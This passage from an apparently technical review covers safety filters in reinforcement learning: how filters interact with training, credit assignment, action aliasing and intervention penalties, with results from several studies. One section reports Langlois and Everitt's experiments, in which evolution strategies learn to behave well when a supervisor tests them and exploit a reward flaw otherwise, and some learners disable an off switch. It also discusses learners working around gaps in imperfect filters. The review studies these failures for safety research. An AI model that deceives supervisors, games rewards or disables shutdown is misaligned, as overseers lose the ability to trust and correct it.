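The task policy then trains behind this filter on the ordinary task reward. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to this set-up, but point out that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the actual controller.

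They also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering protected areas. It stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of runs and kept 97 per cent of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80 per cent. The unfiltered policy with a simplified barrier added did nearly as well, achieving almost the same return and staying safe in 99.71 per cent of runs.

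In a harder test, a push at the start of each run sometimes made the robot fall. FAITH stayed safe in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent without a filter, and learned to fall away from the protected area. Its return was about a third lower, partly because it sacrificed balance to stay away from that area.

### Filters that change during training

A filter that learns alongside the policy breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed environment. Suppose the corridor learner has often proposed 6.5 metres, and each time the filter stopped the robot at 6, where there is no reward, so the learner now assigns the proposal no value. If new data lead the filter to allow the move, this estimate is out of date, and a learner that has stopped exploring may never correct it.

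FAITH holds its filter fixed during each policy update but changes it between updates. To see whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy behind it. On the line task, the new policy's return was −221.1, compared with −220.6 for the original. On a version of the Circle task, it was 18.5, compared with 19.2, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. Changing the filter during training therefore did not visibly lower the return, although the test covered only two tasks with three training runs each.

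Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of learning. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on all the data so far to predict how the machine moves.
2. Inside this model, train a filter to avoid both failures and situations where the ensemble's predictions are too uncertain.
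3. Freeze the filter, train a new policy behind it from scratch, and add the new experience to the data.

Each round has a fixed filter and therefore its own cap. As data accumulate, the uncertain region shrinks, so the next filter permits more and the cap can rise. Starting from scratch also discards outdated ratings, but Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that it uses a lot of computation.

The filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and accepts those on one side. The length of its output, u, ranges from 0 to 1 and determines how much it refuses. For a machine with one control between −1 and 1, a u of 0.25 leaves 75 per cent of the range, and a u of 0.9 leaves 10 per cent. Training penalises large values of u, which makes the filter more permissive. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked well but the task policy earned less reward, as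 expected from the cap.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to reach a goal while balancing a pole, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten random seeds, it reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with three other methods. On the cart task, no seed had more than one failure, and returns rose from round to round as the uncertain region shrank. On the walker, the region shrank less and returns stayed level. They consider this a limitation of the method in complex systems.

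Dyna-SAuR achieved at least as much return as the two comparison methods designed for safety. The third comparison method, which had no safety mechanism, achieved more return than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. Without knowing the highest return a safe policy could achieve, one can't tell how much of that gap was necessary for safety and how much was due to over-caution.

The designer also has to specify for Dyna-SAuR which states are failures, so only the machine's motion is uncertain. The same loop would help with an unknown constraint only if experience in permitted places gave information about forbidden ones, which it does not in the corridor.

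### Taking the filter away

The theorem's third claim is about the policy and filter together. It does not say that the policy is safe, or even competent, without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both cases on a simulated quadrotor. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed each proposal as little as possible. In some versions, they also subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250:

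| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violations penalised | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With small correction penalties, the policies trained behind the filter were almost useless without it. Behind a filter, an unsafe proposal and its safe replacement have the same result, so the task reward does not favour the safe one. For example, if the corridor's goal is right at the edge, proposing 8 metres and proposing 20 metres both earn the reward, but without the filter, the 20-metre proposal sends the robot over the edge.

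A correction penalty distinguishes between the two proposals, but it also changes the learning signal. With a penalty weight of 10 or more, policies kept their average return when the filter was removed. However, every policy in the study violated the constraints when it flew without the filter, and none did with it.

### Adding a filter only at deployment

The first row of the table shows the opposite change. A policy trained without a filter lost about 10 per cent of its return when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added one. Training behind the filter recovered more than half of this loss, but the resulting return was only about 2 per cent higher than that of the unfiltered policy that had learned from penalties for violations. This difference is small compared with the spread in the results.

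Results were similar in five flights with a real quadrotor. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the policy without penalties and 312 for one trained with penalties. The filter's clearest benefit was during training, where it reduced the share of steps with violations from 83 to 0.2 per cent in the simulation. Some filtered versions also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

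The effect is larger on other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained FAITH's task policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 on the Circle task and from −220.6 to −230.5 on the line task.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that compete with each other. Two simulated four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its filter must keep it safe whatever the opponent does.

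Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to such games. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. They prove that an equilibrium behind perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. A perfect filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so any gain from switching to another safe policy would also have been available behind the filter. The result does not cover an opponent that uses unsafe policies.

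In the experiments, their method, S2C, used the same learned filter during training and play. Four other methods trained without a filter, and Wu and colleagues tested each of them both without one and with S2C's filter added. The arrows show the change when they added it:

| Training method | Equal roles: won | Equal roles: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
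| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Violations penalised | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

Adding the filter usually made the robots safer, but it did not make them much better at the game. When one robot attacked and the other defended, three of the four methods won fewer games with the filter. The win rate of the policy whose training episodes had ended at a violation fell by 22 percentage points, and the policy became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter often interrupted these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions. Even with its learned filter, S2C was unsafe in 10 to 12 per cent of games.

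On a real robot against a human opponent, S2C succeeded in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender. The best alternative succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. Over ten rounds, differences this small are only weak evidence that S2C is better.

### Robot models that learn from demonstrations

A policy can also be prepared for a filter without being trained behind it. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, which normally include no filter interventions, so a model may be unable to continue when a filter pushes the robot off its usual route.

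Huang and colleagues trained two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. In the tests, an obstacle blocked the direct route. The filter located it with a camera and kept a real robot arm from hitting it. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision:

| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
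|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct routes | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the models trained on direct routes hit the obstacle in every run. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then almost never finished the task. Demonstrations of other routes solved most of this problem, even though the demonstrators used no filter and the number of demonstrations stayed at 200. The skill also transferred between tasks. When half of π0.5's demonstrations were detours from the sponge task, its success rate on the drawer task rose from 5 to 65 per cent.

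Huang and colleagues offer a short proof of why this should work. Adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations that arise under the filter, provided the demonstrations resemble those situations more closely than the direct routes do. The proof treats these situations as fixed, but a retrained policy will take different routes and trigger the filter in different places. The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence.

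π0.5 still needed the filter, even with the better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 per cent of runs after training on varied routes and in 65 per cent after training on detours. With obstacles unlike those in the training data, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

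## How blocked and replaced actions change the learning signal

When a filter overrides a task policy during training, the policy proposes one action but the machine executes another, and the reward results from the executed action. Reinforcement learning attributes rewards to actions, so the designer has to decide whether to attribute this reward to the proposed action or the executed one.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

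Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

Suppose the corridor robot is at its limit and can go forward or stop. The filter replaces "forward" with "stop", stopping earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. The learner proposes "forward". The table shows both estimates after this step and after many steps in which the learner has tried both proposals:

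| What the learner records | Forward, one step | Stop, one step | Forward, many steps | Stop, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Executed action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Executed action and penalised proposal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the learner records only the proposed action, it becomes indifferent between "forward" and "stop" and has no reason to stop proposing "forward". If it records only the executed action, the estimate for "forward" never changes, because the filter never lets the robot go forward. In this example the learner settles on "stop", but if the estimate for "forward" had started at 5, the learner would propose "forward" indefinitely.

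Krasowski and colleagues compared these four options on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter projected unsafe actions or replaced them with random safe ones. Recording the executed action seemed to help with projection but reduced performance with replacement. They expect recording the executed action to suit off-policy methods better than on-policy ones, because only off-policy methods can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

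Researchers still disagree about whether the learner should train on the proposed action or the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because otherwise the learner assigns outcomes to actions that never happened. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the proposed action for actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) proposes actions and another (the critic) rates them. The actor shifts towards proposals with high ratings. If the critic has learned only from executed actions, its ratings of refused proposals are guesses, and the actor may learn from those guesses.

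In tests, the two choices gave the same results on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent never learned the task in one of five training runs with the executed-action critic. Its return in that run was 31, compared with about 136 in successful runs, and it violated a constraint in 92 per cent of episodes despite the filter.

### Which algorithms ignore the filter

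The choice also affects whether a learner tries to avoid the filter's interventions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one function to the ordinary process. The function, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals the policy's own probability, π(a | s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act.

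Langlois and Everitt analyse four algorithms. The first three record the executed action but make different assumptions about the next one:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy proposes | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the machine executes | Avoids states where they reduce reward |
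| Evolution strategies | None, since it compares whole policies by total reward | Avoids them in any way that raises reward |

Q-learning learns from the result of the action that was executed, then assumes the agent will be free to take the best next action. It therefore ignores interventions and learns the policy that would be best without a filter. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that may change its current action. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that receive more reward, including any that do so by deceiving a supervisor.

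The convergence proofs for the first three require the machine to execute every action in every state again and again. A strict filter prevents this, as it does with "forward" in the corridor.

In the main experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, with a 10 per cent chance of ending up in the other. It could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

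Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game:

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
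| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn low reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their policies make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two smaller tests show that ignoring interventions has a drawback. In the first, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it disabled an off switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

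If the designer records the proposed action instead, the intervention becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. This works only if the intervention depends solely on the state and the proposed action, as with a filter that checks one proposal at a time. Oh and colleagues rely on this kind of record in their theorem about perfect filters.

A learner that adapts to an imperfect filter's interventions can also learn to work around them, as the Road Runner agent did. Suppose two dangerous actions, X and Y, would each earn a reward of 5. The filter replaces X with a safe action that earns 1, but it misses Y. A learner that records the actions it proposes finds that X earns 1 and Y earns 5, so it switches to Y. If the learner instead records the actions executed, and it knew before the filter was added that X and Y both earn 5, it has no reason to switch.

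However, if that learner starts with the filter in place, it observes only Y earning 5 and still chooses Y. Ignoring interventions removes the incentive to look for gaps in the filter but does not stop the learner from repeating a dangerous action that gets through and earns a high reward.

### Correcting the update under projection

Projection, which control barrier filters compute with a quadratic program, can reduce performance even if the filter is perfect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) explain why and derive a correction for each of three kinds of learning method.

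Q-learning that records executed actions can miss the best safe action, because the filter projects an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action, which need not be the best one. Suppose actions up to 1.0 are safe and the learner estimates that 2.0 is the best action. The filter projects 2.0 to 1.0, which is worth 3, even if the safe action 0.2 is worth 6. The remedy is to choose the highest-rated action within the safe set and to restrict the maximum in the Q-learning update to that set. A learner that records proposed actions avoids the problem because it learns that proposing 2.0 yields only 3.

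Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases expected reward. For a deterministic policy, which proposes one definite action a in each state, the correct direction is the average of

(change in a per change in θ) × M × (change in value per change in b),

where b is the executed action and M measures how much b changes when a changes. If the filter passes the proposal, M is 1. If there are two controls and only the first has reached a fixed limit, M keeps the effect of the second and removes that of the first.

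An update that leaves out M generally points in the wrong direction. For example, if reward increases towards the forbidden region, the uncorrected update keeps moving the proposed action further out, although the executed action stays at the boundary.

A stochastic policy draws its proposal at random. The correct direction is then the average of

∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, b),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ and A is the advantage, meaning how much better the executed action is than the policy's average. The probability comes from the proposed action and the advantage from the executed one. The probability of b would not work, because projection moves many different proposals to the same points on the boundary, and the probability density has infinite spikes there.

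Zhang and colleagues train FAITH's task policy similarly, using the probabilities of proposed actions and the returns of filtered runs. Gros and colleagues tested only the stochastic version, on one simple simulated system, and did not compare it with an uncorrected update.

### Action aliasing

A correct update can still be zero when a filter projects several proposed actions to the same action, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

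Suppose the filter's limit is 1.0 and executing action b gives a reward of −(b − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5. The filter projects every proposal above 1.0 to 1.0, so all of them receive −0.25. A policy that proposes 2.0 should lower its proposal, but a small change doesn't affect its reward.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building the filter into training. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic rates proposed actions. An accurate critic gives every proposed action above 1.0 the same rating, so the slope of its ratings is zero there.

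The other approach makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the critic rates executed actions. At an executed action of 1.0, the critic's slope is −1, which correctly favours a smaller action. But the learning signal has to pass back through the projection, which multiplies it by M, the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposed action. Changing the proposal from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the executed action at 1.0, so M is 0 and the policy receives a signal of −1 × 0 = 0.

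With several controls, the learning signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but at a corner it can disappear in every direction. A filter that switches to a fixed backup action loses even more of the signal. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action then does not depend on the policy at all.

The best achievable return is the same in both designs. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the updates are also identical for some methods with stochastic policies, such as A2C, because the critic evaluates only states. With deterministic policies, they expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy. An imperfect critic may retain some slope where an accurate one would be flat, but the zero in the projection's derivative is exact.

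Their experiments with TD3, a method for training deterministic policies, support this. Without any remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly higher returns than building it into the policy on three of four tasks, and slightly lower returns on the fourth. Building it into the policy also made training 3.6 to 12 times slower.

Aliasing can still prevent learning completely when the filter is part of the environment. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-and-pole tasks, 4 of 10 training runs never learned. In one failed run, the filter turned 55 per cent of the action range into a single action, and the critic's ratings varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

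### Intervention penalties

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖a − b‖²,

where w is a chosen weight. With w = 0.5, proposing 2.0 costs 0.5 and proposing 3.0 costs 2, so smaller proposals now earn more. Once the proposal is below 1.0, the penalty is zero and the task reward guides it to 0.5.

If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the lost signal, because the penalty's signal also has to pass through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues therefore tested two alternatives that act directly on the proposed action. A distance loss penalises the current correction, but it can push the proposed action only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Their new penalty critic also estimates future corrections and can guide the policy into the interior of the set.

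The table shows average returns with TD3. For each remedy, it gives the best result among four weights from 0.1 to 2, which favours the remedies. Values closer to zero are better:

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
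| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies helped on every task when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter was part of the environment, the penalty helped on two tasks and reduced the return on the other two. Results varied widely between runs.

The results depend heavily on the penalty weight. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 reduced the return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the filter rarely intervened even without a penalty. With A2C on the navigation task, the same weight reduced the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and increased the average number of interventions from 57 to 100. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a weight of 0.3 rescued all four failed runs, while a weight of 1 rescued one of them only partially.

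In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because a policy can always propose the action that the filter would have executed and earn the same reward without a penalty. The losses must therefore come from the learning process, for example because a large penalty outweighs the task reward early in training.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that penalising interventions can help a policy keep its return without the filter but does not guarantee its safety. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, safety without the filter depended on the task. Their penalised policies violated a protected constraint in at most 2.1 per cent of episodes on each quadrotor task, but in at least 80 per cent on two simulated walking and running tasks. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in its reward could still reach the goal without the filter.

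### How false refusals add to these effects

Krasowski and colleagues note that even filters with a formal proof of safety block some safe actions, because they accept only actions they can verify as safe.

Each false refusal enlarges the region of aliasing. Suppose proposals can range from −3 to 3 and the true limit is 1.0. A perfect filter makes the reward flat over a third of the range. If a conservative filter sets the limit at 0, the flat part grows to half of the range and includes 0.5, the best safe action. Proposing 0.5 then earns −0.25, the same as proposing 3.0.

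When a filter always replaces a proposed action of 0.5 with 0, what the learner learns depends on which action it records. If it records the proposed action, it learns that 0.5 is no better than 0. If it records the executed action, it never observes the result of 0.5, so its estimate for 0.5 depends on the starting value or on how the network generalizes from other actions.

An intervention penalty teaches the learner to avoid safe actions that the filter wrongly rejects. With w = 1, proposing the best safe action, 0.5, earns −0.5, so the learner rates it as worse than 0. The penalty depends only on what the filter did, so the learner can't tell a false refusal from a correct one. A stochastic policy may also add its own margin. If its proposals are centred on the limit, about half fall outside and incur a penalty, which gives the learner a reason to move the centre further inside.

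The penalty's effect on the policy can persist after the limit is corrected, like the corridor learner's outdated estimate for 6.5 metres. If new data lead the engineer to move the limit from 0 to 1.0, a policy trained with the penalty may rarely try 0.5. A policy trained without the penalty might still propose 0.5, and its reward would immediately rise from −0.25 to 0.

Penalties can also slow the filter's own learning. GoOSE tests an uncertain action only when the task policy proposes something that depends on it, so if the policy learns to avoid uncertain proposals, GoOSE runs fewer tests. A drop in refusals could therefore mean either that the filter has improved or that the policy has stopped making uncertain proposals.

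The filter's two kinds of error also reinforce each other. A penalty makes safe actions that the filter wrongly blocks less attractive, but it does not affect the hazards the filter misses, because those pass unchanged. In the example with X and Y, a penalty would make X even less attractive compared with Y, although both are dangerous.

Basing the penalty on the constraint posterior might improve on a fixed penalty. In the corridor, the filter with δ = 0.05 refuses a move to 6.5 metres, although the move is safe with probability 0.9. A fixed penalty is as large for this move as for one that is certainly unsafe. Multiplying the penalty by the probability of being unsafe, 0.1, would make the learner more likely to propose the move again, but would also weaken the signal that counters aliasing. None of these experiments tests such a penalty or measures how the learning signal changes as false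 refusals increase.
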